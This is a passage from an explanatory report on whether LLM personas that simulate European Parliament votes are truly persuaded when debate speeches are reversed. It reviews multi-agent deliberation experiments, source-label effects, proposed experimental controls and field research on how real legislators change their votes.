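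Bandaru and colleagues suggest that the models hold Democratic-leaning views by default and return to them when they have to commit. However, agents were asked to reflect any shifts in opinion in their closing statements, which encourages such shifts. The ratio can also become very large when an agent's opening and middle scores are nearly equal. These problems make −2.18 a poor measure of the size of the effect, although they don't explain why only Republicans moved away from their starting point.

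Speaking order also complicates the comparison, because it significantly affected average scores on three of the four topics and the Democrat always spoke last in the main experiments. By the closing statements, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or a neutral agent had opened the debate, so order probably matters less for final positions.

The drift did not occur in every debate. In the basic Llama 3.2 debate on gun control, the Republican first became more favourable and then more strongly opposed. Views became more extreme when two Republicans and a neutral agent debated illegal immigration, and when two Democrats and a neutral agent debated abortion and gun violence. A default lean may influence a persona's views, but the topic and the other participants can have a stronger effect.

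Bandaru and colleagues also found that Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek agents often repeated the same arguments and changed their attitudes little, while Llama and GPT agents were more volatile. Similarly, only the Llama models changed their votes in the replay without personas. Llama may respond more to whatever is in its prompt, which is another reason to test the group differences on a second model family.

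### Whose arguments a model accepts

A more recent experiment suggests another way the default lean could affect a replay. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 150,000 conversations in which simulated users tried to persuade a model. They tested four models, including Llama-3-70B, which is closely related to the one used in the replay.

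The researchers separated users' political values from the positions they defended. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it gives the state too much power. The models were more receptive to left-leaning users even when both defended the same position. Training models on political articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia could largely erase or reverse this difference.

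Reversing a speech can change its values as well as its stance. In the published AI Act example, the real speaker wants civil rights protected but also wants Europe to become a hotspot for innovation. The reversed speech puts civil rights and caution ahead of innovation. If such reasons sway a model more, the new values may change its vote even though a different argument for the same position would not have.

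Elbouanani and colleagues tested models without political personas, so their results can't show whether a far-right persona shares this preference. If it does, the preference would most affect personas from the parties least likely to find such arguments appealing.

### Divided groups and uncertain votes

The table of real votes suggests a simpler explanation. The more often a group voted FOR in reality, the less it changed from FOR to AGAINST in the Llama3-8B replay, with only slight departures from that order.

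The default-lean explanation is difficult to test with these data because the default Llama3-8B voted FOR on all but one of the proposals. A group's distance from the default is therefore almost the same as its share of votes that were not FOR. ID and ECR are far from the default, but they are also the groups where party label is the least reliable predictor of a vote. In S&D, the label nearly always predicts a FOR vote.

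Personas with uncertain votes change their votes more easily, even if the arguments affect everyone equally. Other experiments show the same pattern. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models whose first answers expressed more doubt were more likely to abandon them when challenged. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and then to answer again. Even when they hid the first answer and supplied no new information, Google's Gemma 3 changed some answers, especially those it had been less confident about.

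Uncertainty and default lean may be part of the same process. A model that has trouble portraying an ID member might give FOR and AGAINST similar probabilities, and a small shift in those probabilities would then change the vote. That would support Kreutner and colleagues' explanation for the persona's instability, but it would not mean that the arguments affected the persona unusually strongly. The published results include votes but not probabilities, so readers can't tell a large shift from a small one near the threshold.

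Kreutner and colleagues left written reasons out of the Llama3-70B replay, which may have increased the uncertainty. They found that such reasons improved predictions, especially for personas that vote differently from the default model. Vote-only prompts lowered the original score for ECR and GUE/NGL, but not for ID. Including the reasons might have made some of these personas less likely to change their votes, although Llama3-8B's far-right personas changed many votes even with them.

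*Demographics and Democracy* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) provides some evidence that stronger cues help. Adding an MEP's European group to a prompt containing the MEP's own speech improved predictions for the far left and far right, and the label apparently helped less for the centre. In the replay, however, the personas already included both the group and the national party, and the outer groups still changed votes most often.

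### Changes that corrected a mistake

Some personas may have changed their votes because the critical speeches brought them closer to their party's real position. The original simulation produced too many FOR votes, so a switch to AGAINST was sometimes a correction.

On foreign affairs, for example, the real GUE/NGL line was AGAINST on both the Ukraine Facility and the enlargement report, but the study's best simulation had predicted FOR on both. If the personas' frequent vote changes in this area were from FOR to AGAINST, the replay made them more realistic and moved them away from the default model's usual vote, so it would be strange to count those changes as failures to stay in character.

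ECR may have benefited in the same way. The best simulation predicted that the group would support eight proposals it actually opposed, including rules on ecodesign, the energy performance of buildings and urban wastewater. The reversed speeches may have given ECR personas a reason to vote AGAINST that they had lacked.

Corrections are a less convincing explanation for ID. On at least seven proposals, including the AI Act and the regulation on waste shipments, ID's real line was FOR and the simulated line was AGAINST. The opposite mistake never occurred. For ID as a group, a move towards FOR was therefore more likely to be a correction than a move towards AGAINST, although individual members often departed from the group line.

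These comparisons use the version of Llama3-70B that wrote out its reasons, while the replay started from the slightly less accurate vote-only version. The score fell across the whole parliament, so corrections can't have outweighed new mistakes overall, but they could have within GUE/NGL or ECR. Publishing the replay's accuracy for each group would settle this without a new simulation.

### Shorter and more polished speeches

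The changes in length, tone and fluency that came with the reversal could also have changed votes.

A difference in every persona's prompt can still affect some personas more than others. Suppose shorter speeches make the model rely more on what it associates with a party. The S&D persona would usually still vote FOR, so its vote would not change. For the ECR persona, the model may associate conservatives with opposing new environmental laws. That persona would then switch to AGAINST because the speeches contained less information, even if their new arguments had no influence.

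Tone could affect the centre right differently. In the real debate on hate speech, one opponent calls the proposal a "disguised wokist offensive", which an EPP persona might not endorse. The reversed speech on repair praises the law's aims and politely asks for caution. If most reversed speeches resemble it, opponents in the replay would sound more moderate, and a moderate persona might be more likely to vote with them.

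### Why some far-right personas moved towards FOR

In the Llama3-8B replay, many ECR and ID personas moved from AGAINST to FOR, which Kreutner and colleagues describe as unexpected. They suggest that the model has difficulty portraying these politicians and that different arguments therefore change its simulated votes more easily.

If persuasion alone explained the vote changes, personas should mostly have moved towards AGAINST, because most of the debates had become more critical of the proposals. Persuasion could explain moves to FOR in the debates that started out mostly critical and became more favourable. But ID's median of 14.3% means that at least this share moved to FOR on at least 24 of the 47 proposals. Since most debates became more critical, those proposals must include at least one whose debate did, and probably many.

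One possible explanation is that the model slipped out of the ID persona. The default Llama3-8B supported 38 proposals even after the reversal, so a model that lost the persona would usually vote FOR. For this to explain the result, the persona must have faded more in the replay than in the first run. The real speeches may have helped keep the model in character, because an angry far-right speech is an example of how such a politician argues, while a reversed version that politely supports the law is not.

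The model may also identify the speech from a persona's own side by its wording. If the real ID speaker attacked a proposal, the reversed speech supports it but keeps much of the subject matter. An ID persona that follows this speech would move from AGAINST to FOR even though the debate as a whole became more negative, which would be a fairly good portrayal of party loyalty. If this explanation is right, the moves to FOR should be concentrated on proposals that the group's own speaker had opposed. Researchers could check this with the existing votes.

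Rerun noise fits ID's figures well. If every ID persona had an 18% chance of voting FOR in each run, about 15% of the votes would move in each direction without any influence from the speeches. Such personas would give the same vote three times in a row only 56% of the time, compared with 87.1% for all models and personas in the study, which counts against this explanation. But ID is a small group that the models portray poorly, so its personas could be much less consistent than average. Noise fits ECR less well, because about twice as many of its votes moved to AGAINST (10.6%) as to FOR (5.1%), and noise would produce roughly equal numbers.

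## Controls that separate the effect of arguments from other causes

In Kreutner and colleagues' replay, votes could change because of the new arguments, but also because of random variation, shorter speeches or a different writing style. To separate these causes, researchers need more versions of the experiment, called arms, that each change only some of these factors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a study of simulated Korean citizens, provides the strongest evidence that such arms matter, because its arms ruled out the most obvious interpretation of the results.

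### Agents that changed sides alone

The researchers tested six models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Each agent received the profile of a fictional Korean citizen and chose between two policies, such as stronger penalties or voluntary efforts to tackle environmental problems. Six agents, three from each side, then held a live debate over three rounds. In each round, every agent read the discussion so far and spoke once. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent the original question again and kept the answers out of the discussion.

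Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed position during the debates. On six of seven questions, the even split became a clear majority. A reader of the transcripts would probably conclude that the agents had persuaded one another.

In the monologue arm, agents also spoke three times but saw only their own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the final number of agents on each side still differed from the number in the debates by less than half an agent on average, even allowing for sampling error. Across the models, 39% to 44% of agents changed sides in monologues, compared with 41% to 50% in debates.

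Another arm also removed the speaking, so agents only answered the same question again. This changed 16% of answers (5% to 30% depending on the model), even though the private questions used a temperature of zero. The changes left the groups close to an even split, so rerun noise can explain some of the individual changes in the debates but not the majorities that formed. Those majorities appeared once agents began producing arguments, whether or not anyone else contributed.

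In the last arm, one line in the first-round prompt told each agent which side it supported. The share of agents changing sides fell from 40–49% to 0–15%, depending on the model. In a related test with GPT-6-sol, agents first argued for an assigned side, and none later switched. When the researchers hid an agent's own speeches before asking the private question, 47% switched, but hiding a same-side colleague's speeches made no difference. This suggests that agents kept their assigned sides because their answers depended heavily on text that the prompt presented as their own.

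Telling a simulated legislator how it voted in the first run would probably prevent most vote changes when the debate is replayed, whatever arguments the new speeches contained.

The other agents had some effect. GPT-6-sol agents' final answers differed between a debate and a monologue 4.6 percentage points more often than between two monologues (95% interval 2.1 to 7.3). This figure allows for rerun noise and is far smaller than a before-and-after count would give. For GPT-6-sol, the effect on whole groups was largest on the one question that had divided the personas from the start.

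On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol groups ended close together whether they began unanimous for one policy, unanimous for the other or evenly split. They ended on the side that most personas had chosen in the initial survey. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a similar drift in some model families, where agents' opinions moved outside the range in which they had started. A persona that drifts in this way can change its vote without being persuaded.

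This did not show in the transcripts. Two other models scored the monologues at least as highly as the debates for justification and respect. On nearly every measure, groups in which nobody changed sides also scored about as well as groups in which 47% did, or better.

### A simulated poll beside a real one

The researchers then compared their agents with a real panel. In 2017 the South Korean government suspended construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a citizens' panel whether to resume it. Interviewers surveyed 20,006 people by telephone, the organisers selected 500 of them, and 471 took part in the final session, according to *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021). Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, describes a 70-page sourcebook, 11 video lectures and a three-day forum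 where members heard presentations from both sides, discussed them in groups of nine or ten and questioned the presenters. Jung (2017) reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* that the panel voted 59.5% to 40.5% to resume construction.

For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from records of people who had answered the first survey, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in groups of six or spoke in monologues. The table shows the percentage who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

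| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

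The panel's 59.2% excludes the 3.3% of members who were still undecided, which is probably why it differs slightly from the announced result. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's recommendation. The debates and monologues again ended fairly close together, at most nine points apart.

Telling agents how their real counterparts had first answered brought the final figures closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents adopted the side they were given. Of the agents who had chosen a different side themselves after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% ended on the side named in the prompt.

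*Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 panel members were undecided before the three-day session and only about 13 afterwards. Combined with the percentages in the table, these counts imply that support for resuming rose from roughly 200 people to 270, and support for halting from roughly 140 to 190. Well over 100 people changed their answer, but the percentage moved by only a tenth of a point. A simulation could therefore match that percentage without reproducing any of these changes.

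The agents may have differed from the panel partly because they knew less. They were given two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the panel had a sourcebook, lectures and three days of discussion. This gap in information doesn't explain why monologues produced much the same result as debates.

Knowing the real outcome may also have influenced the models, since all six could name the panel's recommendation when asked directly. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a fictional plant called Garam and removed the date and local place names. No model came more than two points closer to the panel's final result, and three moved further away, so knowing the outcome does not explain the mismatch. But the new name also affected the results, and with GPT-6-luna the post-debate share in favor of resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7%.

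To test whether a model is reproducing votes from its training data, a parliamentary simulation could give each law an invented title and remove identifying details from the speeches. If the model was reproducing those votes, reversing the speeches should change more votes under the invented title than under the real one. Because a new title can shift votes by itself, researchers should test the invented title with both the real and the reversed speeches.

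### The same argument from different sources

The Shin-Kori agents also received an argument against their current position under four different labels. The wording of the argument stayed the same.

| Source given for the argument | GPT-6-sol agents who switched sides | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last contribution | 93% | 81–93% |
| No source | 75% | 36–91% |
| An expert who has studied the issue | 34% | 15–76% |
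| Another participant | 18% | 10–57% |

The label alone raised GPT-6-sol's switching rate from 18% to 93%. It is unclear why the agents so often followed words labeled as their own. They may have been keeping their answers consistent, or the model may have treated the label as an instruction about which side to take.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) found a much smaller effect from a label. Models answered yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, with the relevant evidence in the prompt, and were then asked to reconsider. The first follow-up prompt only asked for reflection, the second added that an unnamed assistant disagreed, and the third described that assistant as a specialist. Subtracting the first reversal rate from the second gives the effect of disagreement, and subtracting the second from the third gives the effect of the specialist label.

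In the cleanest test, both assistants gave the same two-sentence argument, and the prompts differed only in how they described the source. Labeling the source a specialist raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models and by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones. A label may matter less when the evidence settles the question than it does in a dispute about nuclear power.

Other experiments also found that the effect depends on the model and the task. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 models ranked both institutional sources above both personal ones. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports much smaller differences. Attributing a statement to "a person" instead of no one raised agreement by 0.67% in OpenAI's o3-mini, while DeepSeek Reasoner, Mistral and Grok 2 agreed slightly less.

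Real MEPs know who is speaking, but the personas in the European Parliament replay did not. Researchers could label each speech with the speaker's group, then run the real and reversed speeches both with and without labels. If labels increase the number of changed votes, personas may be following their own group's spokesperson, and if labels reduce it, the model may be discounting arguments from other groups.

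A few personas represent the MEPs who gave the speeches. If the speakers' names were restored, each of these personas would be shown a speech under its own name that argues the opposite of what the MEP said. The Shin-Kori result suggests that nearly all of them would accept it. Labeling speeches by group rather than by name reduces this problem, and researchers can also count the six or seven speakers in each debate separately.

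### Controls for a parliamentary replay

The table lists controls that researchers could add to a replay. Kreutner and colleagues ran only the first. Other researchers have tried some of the others in different settings (see the last column). The rest are proposals without results.

| Control | Compare the votes with | What the difference isolates | Already run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original prompt | The first run | Rerun noise | Yes, but without a separate figure for the replay's set-up |
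| Rewrite the speeches without changing their stance | The original speeches, after allowing for noise | Writing style and other side effects of rewriting | Not for debates |
| Remove the speeches | The real and the reversed speeches | What speeches add to the persona and title | Only with prompts that gave no party |
| Match the length of real and reversed speeches | The usual reversed speeches | Length and lost detail | Not in a replay |
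| Use a second model to write the reversals | The first model's reversals | One writer's habits | No |
| Reverse only the speech from the persona's own group | The real speeches | Loyalty to the group's speaker | No |
| Replace each speech with a one-line verdict | The full speeches | The reasons, as opposed to the number of speakers on each side | Only on factual questions |
| Restore the speakers' groups | The same speeches without labels | The influence of the source | In other settings |
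| Invent a title for the law | The real title | Memory of the real vote | For the Shin-Kori poll |

Each persona should receive the speeches in the same order in every arm. Kreutner and colleagues shuffled the speeches, and if the replay shuffles them differently for a persona, the two prompts will differ in speech order as well as in arguments.

Removing the speeches would help explain why the default Qwen models supported as many proposals after the reversal as before. If their votes stay the same without speeches, Qwen is probably voting on the title alone. If the votes change, Qwen uses the speeches, perhaps for information about what the law contains, but the speakers' stance has little effect on its votes. The same run would show which personas already have a settled vote before the debate.

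An ordinary paraphrase keeps a speech's stance, but it is not a close match for a reversal. A paraphrase of the repair speech would keep the passage on spare parts, while the reversed version lost it and gained an objection about small firms. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) offer a better approach in *RATE*. They studied reward models, which score answers during the training of language models, to measure how much a single feature, such as a positive tone, affects the score. A language model asked to change one feature of a text often also fixes typos or alters the length. So they had the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the original feature, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing one with the original.

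In the repair debate, the second rewrite would turn the critical speech back into a favourable one. It would probably include a promise that small repair firms will cope, but it could not restore the point about spare parts, because the first rewrite had dropped it. The two rewrites would cover similar topics in similar English and differ mainly in stance.

The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in either direction, which is doubtful for political speeches. Llama3-70B turned confident praise of the repair law into polite caution, but it might turn polite caution into only mild praise, or into more confident praise than the original. Researchers should measure whether the two versions match in length and tone.

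To match the speeches' lengths, shortening the real speech is safer than padding the reversed one. Tang and Lin padded some prompts with sentences such as "Take a moment to consider the excerpt before responding." They acknowledge that this filler consists of instructions and varied between conditions, so those comparisons did not isolate the label perfectly. Cutting the real repair speech to the length of the reversed one would add no new text, and if the cuts include the passage on spare parts, both versions will lack that information.

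The far-right personas that moved towards FOR may have recognised their own side's speech and followed it. Reversing only ID's speech would test this, because changing one speech out of seven barely affects the overall balance of the debate. If many ID personas still change their votes while those of other groups do not, they are probably following that speech. The opposite check is to reverse the other six speeches and leave ID's unchanged.

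One-line verdicts, such as "I oppose this proposal," can show whether a persona responds to the reasons in a speech or only to how many speakers support the law. If these verdicts change as many votes as full critical speeches, the reasons add little. Tang and Lin found that giving the specialist a reason raised reversals by 12.7 to 35.6 points compared with a bare answer, although the amount of filler also varied in that test.

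Even a well-matched prompt can suggest things the researchers did not intend. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) warns that editing one factor in a prompt may change others, and notes that human participants also fill in missing information. From a mostly hostile debate, a model might infer that the law is badly drafted or unpopular with voters. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) recommends telling the model what the experiment varies and how the researchers chose the values. In a replay, the prompt could state that the researchers picked each speech's stance at random, so the balance of the debate would no longer be a clue about the law. But a model told this may discount all the speeches as artificial, so the disclosure is better suited to an extra experimental arm than to the standard prompt.

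### Subtracting the other causes

In the earlier invented example, reversing the speeches changed the votes of 20 out of 100 personas. Suppose the researchers also repeat the original prompts and run a version with speeches rewritten to keep the same stance.

| Run, compared with the original votes | Votes changed | Increase over the row above | Likely cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speeches again | 8 | 8 | Rerun noise |
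| Rewritten speeches, same stance | 11 | 3 | Rewriting |
| Reversed speeches | 20 | 9 | Stance |

Stance therefore accounts for about nine percentage points, less than half of the raw vote-change rate. This figure is approximate, partly because changes with different causes do not simply add up.

Suppose instead that 22 of the 100 personas are equally likely to vote FOR or AGAINST and the other 78 never change. Repeating the original prompts changes 11 votes on average. Suppose also that the reversed speeches make all 22 certain to vote AGAINST. On average, half of them had already voted that way, so 11 votes change again. Subtracting the first count from the second gives an effect of zero, even though the probability of voting FOR has fallen by 50 points for 22 personas. The net shift would reveal the effect, because FOR loses 11 votes. Repeating the reversed prompts would also reveal it,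 because the votes would no longer vary from run to run.

Style and stance may also interact. Reber and colleagues' method assumes the side effects of rewriting add the same amount to the score whatever the text's main feature. In a debate, fluent English may matter little when a speech praises a law the persona already supports, but make criticism of the same law much more effective. The example would then attribute too few votes to rewriting and too many to stance.

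To test whether fluency affects the votes, researchers need critical speeches in English as rough as the originals. They could machine-translate the reversed speeches into the original speaker's language and back, then compare the votes with those for the fluent versions. If the rough versions change 14 votes and the fluent versions change 20, fluency accounts for part of the nine-point difference.

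Some unintended differences will remain. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models that judge other models' answers, notes that a rewrite can pass its checks and still change something it should have preserved. It concludes that such errors are acceptable if they are small compared with the effect being measured. A two-vote error would matter much less to a nine-vote effect than to a three-vote one.

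Two groups can show the same increase from different baselines, so Tang and Lin also report ratios. Suppose one group goes from 1 changed vote per 100 with same-stance rewrites to 10 with reversed speeches, and another goes from 30 to 39. Both increase by nine points, but changes become ten times as common in the first group, while most of the second group's changes would have happened anyway. The baseline matters most for groups such as ECR and ID, whose personas may be less consistent than average.

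The nine points come from a single debate, and another debate might give two or fifteen. Researchers should do the subtraction separately for each proposal and then resample the proposals to see how much the average varies.

Computing time need not rule out these controls. A vote-only simulation took Kreutner and colleagues much less time than generating the reversed speeches. Repeating the original and reversed prompts and removing the speeches require no new writing, so these controls take the least computing time to add. The next priority would be a second rewrite that restores the original stance, because without it researchers can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of having a machine write them.

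## How much change to expect from real legislators

With good controls, researchers could show that reversing the arguments changed, say, nine in a hundred simulated votes. To judge whether that is too many, they need to know how many real legislators would have changed their votes. No parliament has repeated a debate with the arguments reversed, so any estimate has to come from research on what usually decides legislators' votes.

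### Why the answer may be close to zero

Legislators rarely speak in the chamber to change their opponents' minds. Proksch and Slapin, in *The Politics of Parliamentary Debate*, argue that members mainly use speeches to communicate their positions to their own party, other parties and, above all, voters. Votes decide what becomes law, so parties control them much more tightly than speeches, and many members vote with their leaders even when they disagree.

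Part of this argument applies less well to the European Parliament. In many countries a lost vote can bring down the government, which gives the governing parties a strong reason to enforce discipline. The EU's executive is much more independent of its parliament. Even so, Sorace (2021), in *European Parliament*, describes the European groups as highly cohesive. MEPs have a lot to lose by defying both their group leaders and their national parties, because the leaders influence who gets speaking time, committee chairs and the job of steering a law through the Parliament, and the parties decide who can stand for re-election.

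Most MEPs also have a position to follow before the debate starts. An ordinary debate takes place after a committee has reported on the proposal. Sorace cites Ringe's finding that MEPs tend to vote the same way as their group's members on that committee. Some reports go to a vote without debate. This can happen when very few committee members opposed the report, unless a group or a twentieth of all MEPs object.

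If this account is right, different speeches would change hardly any votes among the Greens or the Socialists. The prediction is less certain for ID, which was far less united, but its members may have been following their national parties rather than the speeches.

A legislator can also find a speech convincing and still vote with the party. Willumsen and Ohberg's *Thinking, Speaking, Doing?* studies this gap in Sweden by comparing legislators' survey answers with their speeches and votes from 1994 to 2018. A replay records only votes, so it should be compared with how real legislators would vote, whatever they privately think.

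### What moves real legislators

Field experiments show that legislators change some positions when they learn something new. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) reports three such experiments in an unnamed US state legislature. Zelizer ran them while interning for its caucuses, which are informal groups of legislators who share an interest.

In the first, Zelizer briefed 76 members of the lower house on four bills each, chosen at random from 16 about military veterans. Each legislator received a one-page report on every assigned bill and discussed it with him in person. He then checked which bills the legislators co-sponsored, meaning they publicly added their names in support.

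The second experiment repeated the briefings a year later to test whether their effects spread between legislators who shared an office. In the third experiment, first-term members from both parties met to discuss one another's bills. Sponsors presented randomly selected bills and answered questions about costs and existing law.

| What happened | Outcome | Rate without it | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
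| Legislator received a staff briefing | Co-sponsorship | 8.1% | +5.4 points |
| Only an officemate received a briefing | Co-sponsorship | 10.4% | +3.5 points |
| Caucus discussed a bill from the other party | Co-sponsorship | 3.9% | +4.4 points |
| Legislator received a briefing on a flawed bill | Yes votes | 93% | −17 points |
| Caucus discussed a bill from the other party | Yes votes | 63% | +10 points, or +35 after adjusting for ideology |

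The results in the first three rows are more reliable, but they concern co-sponsorship rather than votes. Legislators co-sponsor few bills and can ignore the rest, so a briefing may prompt them to express support they would have given anyway in a vote. Parties also pressure legislators less over co-sponsorship than over votes.

The evidence on votes is much thinner. Only one of the 16 bills in the first experiment drew any opposition on the floor. That bill's sponsor had made a drafting error, which the briefings pointed out, and briefed legislators remained less likely to support the bill even after an amendment fixed it. About a quarter of the 76 legislators had received that briefing, so the 17-point difference in support amounts to roughly three votes. Zelizer acknowledges he singled out this bill after the fact.

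The caucus discussions come closest to a debate. Among members of the other party who attended, 38% co-sponsored the selected bills, compared with 10% for the others. But the voting result depends on only eight bills. The adjusted estimate is 35 points, with a standard error of 12.6 and a 95% interval from about 10 to 60 points, and the unadjusted difference is at the bottom of that range. Among members of the sponsor's own party, support was already above 95% and barely changed.

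*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) provides stronger evidence about votes. Before a special session in 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, then sent a random half of the legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion. According to Zelizer, learning that constituents opposed a tax cut made some legislators up to 50 points more likely to vote against it. The session's tax rebate still passed the House by 51 votes to 16, according to Vote Smart.

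Zelizer also describes a 2009 experiment by Bergan in which emails from a grassroots campaign raised support for a smoke-free workplace bill by 8 to 14 points. As with the New Mexico survey, legislators could learn something from these emails about what voters wanted, which is different from hearing a colleague's argument.

### Whose advice legislators follow

Legislators also respond to one another, though the evidence is mixed. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) reanalysed the New Mexico experiment and concluded that its effects had spread between legislators with similar ideologies. In 2016 he corrected a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally similar. The corrected results did not provide enough evidence to conclude that second-hand information had changed anyone's vote.

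Zelizer found clearer signs of such influence between officemates. Across both years of briefings, an officemate's briefing raised co-sponsorship by 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor but only 0.3 points for those that failed in committee. This suggests that legislators look to a colleague when they have to take a position. In a summary of the research, Zelizer reports that the influence was slow to appear. Briefings took place in weeks five to eight of a 14-week session, and officemates were affected around week ten or later.

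The political scientist Christian Fong studied what happened when a member of Congress joined a committee partway through a session. Colleagues who had often co-sponsored that member's bills then voted with the member about 3.9 more times per session, as Fong explains in the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022). The member and these colleagues already agreed on 73% of votes, which limited the room for an increase. Fong interprets the change as legislators following a trusted colleague who has become better informed.

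The source of a briefing may matter too. In Zelizer's second experiment, some legislators heard from an advocate for a veterans' group instead of the caucus's staff. The supplementary materials for *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2018) estimate that the advocate's briefings raised co-sponsorship by 0.7 points and the staff's by 4.4, but both estimates are too uncertain to establish a difference. The speeches in the European Parliament replay are anonymous, so the personas have no such cue.

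### Why these effects are not a target for the replay

The 5 and 17 points from these experiments should not be treated as the correct vote-change rate, because the experiments gave legislators extra information about a bill, while a replay is meant to change only the arguments. The briefings and caucus discussions were also low-profile and took place while many positions were still open, whereas a plenary debate is public and comes after the groups have done most of their work.

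The legislators and bills also differed. Zelizer studied a part-time legislature with little staff support and chose bills with broad appeal across parties. In the Niskanen Center interview, he warns against applying his estimate of officemates' influence to contested issues, on which legislators are better informed. The Shin-Kori citizens' panel is no better a benchmark, because its members had no party to follow.

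Researchers are unlikely to fill this gap with a direct experiment. Zelizer considers it almost always unethical to give legislators misleading information about public policy. To stage a reversed debate without telling the audience, researchers would have to persuade politicians to argue against their own positions before a real vote.

### What would a reversed debate mean?

Even if we knew exactly how legislators behave, the correct number of vote changes would depend on what the reversed speeches represent. Kreutner and colleagues change the speeches without telling the model why they differ. At least three explanations are possible, and a real MEP would probably respond differently to each.

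**Other speakers made different arguments.** Suppose a Socialist MEP is about to vote on the repair law. The proposal is the same and her group still supports it, but she hears several speakers warn that it will burden small firms. She might ask the group's expert about the objection, then vote FOR as planned. Almost no Socialist votes should change. A few more votes might change among MEPs without a clear line to follow, such as some non-attached members.

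This explanation works only if the MEP does not recognise the speakers as her own group's representatives. In the chamber she would know who they were, and if she heard the Socialists' spokesperson attack the law, she would realise that something had changed.

**Every group's spokesperson changed sides.** If the spokesperson now speaks for a new group line, the same MEP would probably vote AGAINST out of loyalty to her group, and it would be wrong to count that as weakness or a failure to stay in character. If the national parties changed sides too, a faithful simulation would change nearly every vote. If her national party still supported the law, she would face conflicting instructions and might abstain.

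Real parties sometimes reverse their positions. In the legislature that Zelizer studied, a bill requiring booster seats for children up to age twelve passed the lower house with the support of two-thirds of its members, including most Republicans. Tea Party activists then attacked it as government interference in parenting. Legislators recalled the bill from the governor's desk and killed it, with two-thirds of the house and nearly all Republicans now opposed. At least a third of the house must have changed sides. A simulation in which Republicans consistently supported the bill would have missed this reversal.

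**The proposal had different merits.** The speeches are the model's main description of each law, so it may treat the reversed versions as evidence that the law itself is worse. If the repair law would really harm small firms and raise prices, an EPP member who cares most about business might vote AGAINST. A Green might still vote FOR because the law reduces waste. The reversed speech on the AI Act, which calls the act too lenient, could even lead some opponents of regulation to vote FOR.

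In this case, a faithful simulation would produce some vote changes, in both directions and at different rates in different groups. Unequal rates would not by themselves show that the model portrays some groups badly. Such changes are also plausible in light of the experiments with real legislators. The New Mexico survey and the briefings on the flawed bill suggest that learning about a law's popularity or its faults can change votes.

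Researchers could remove the ambiguity by adding a short explanation to the prompt.

| Reason the speeches differ | What to add to the prompt | Changes to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Other speakers made different arguments | The existing positions of the MEP's group and national party | Almost none |
| Every group changed sides | The new positions of the group and national party | Nearly all, if the two agree |
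| The proposal has different merits | The new facts about the law | Some, depending on the group and the law |

The first two additions nearly give the model the answer. They would test whether a persona follows its party when the speeches favour the opposite vote, which is narrower than testing how it would vote in a new debate. The third addition leaves more to the model's judgement, but there is no record of how MEPs would have voted on the altered law.

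### Why accuracy on real votes is not enough

A simulation can predict real votes well and still be wrong about how those votes would change. For example, the spokesperson rule, which assigns each group the position in its representative's speech, scored almost as well on the real votes as Llama3-70B's vote-only personas.

The two methods would predict very different votes from reversed speeches. The spokesperson rule would reverse roughly nine in ten votes among members who belong to a group, because about that share of the rewritten speeches took the intended stance. The personas can't have changed nearly that many votes, because their score against the real votes fell only slightly. The spokesperson rule would be closer to the truth if the groups had changed sides, while the personas would be closer if only the speakers' arguments had changed. The original scores can't show which method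 to trust in either case.

For the same reason, the replay's score of 0.753 is hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy. It compares simulated votes after the reversed debate with the MEPs' actual votes after the real one. A high score is good if the MEPs would have ignored the new speeches, but bad if their groups had changed sides.

Real reversals would provide a better test. Researchers could simulate the booster-seat vote twice, first with the information legislators had when they passed the bill and then with news of the activists' campaign, and compare both results with what the legislators did. If a simulation reproduced many such reversals, and also left votes unchanged when real legislators did not change theirs, there would be much stronger reason to trust its predictions about a debate that never took place.

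## What vote changes reveal about how persuadable a model is

A simulated vote can change for at least four reasons, and only one of them is persuasion in the usual sense. A high vote-change rate therefore does not by itself show that a model is easy to persuade. The table shows how each reason could explain an EPP persona voting FOR the repair law after the real speeches and AGAINST it after the reversed ones.

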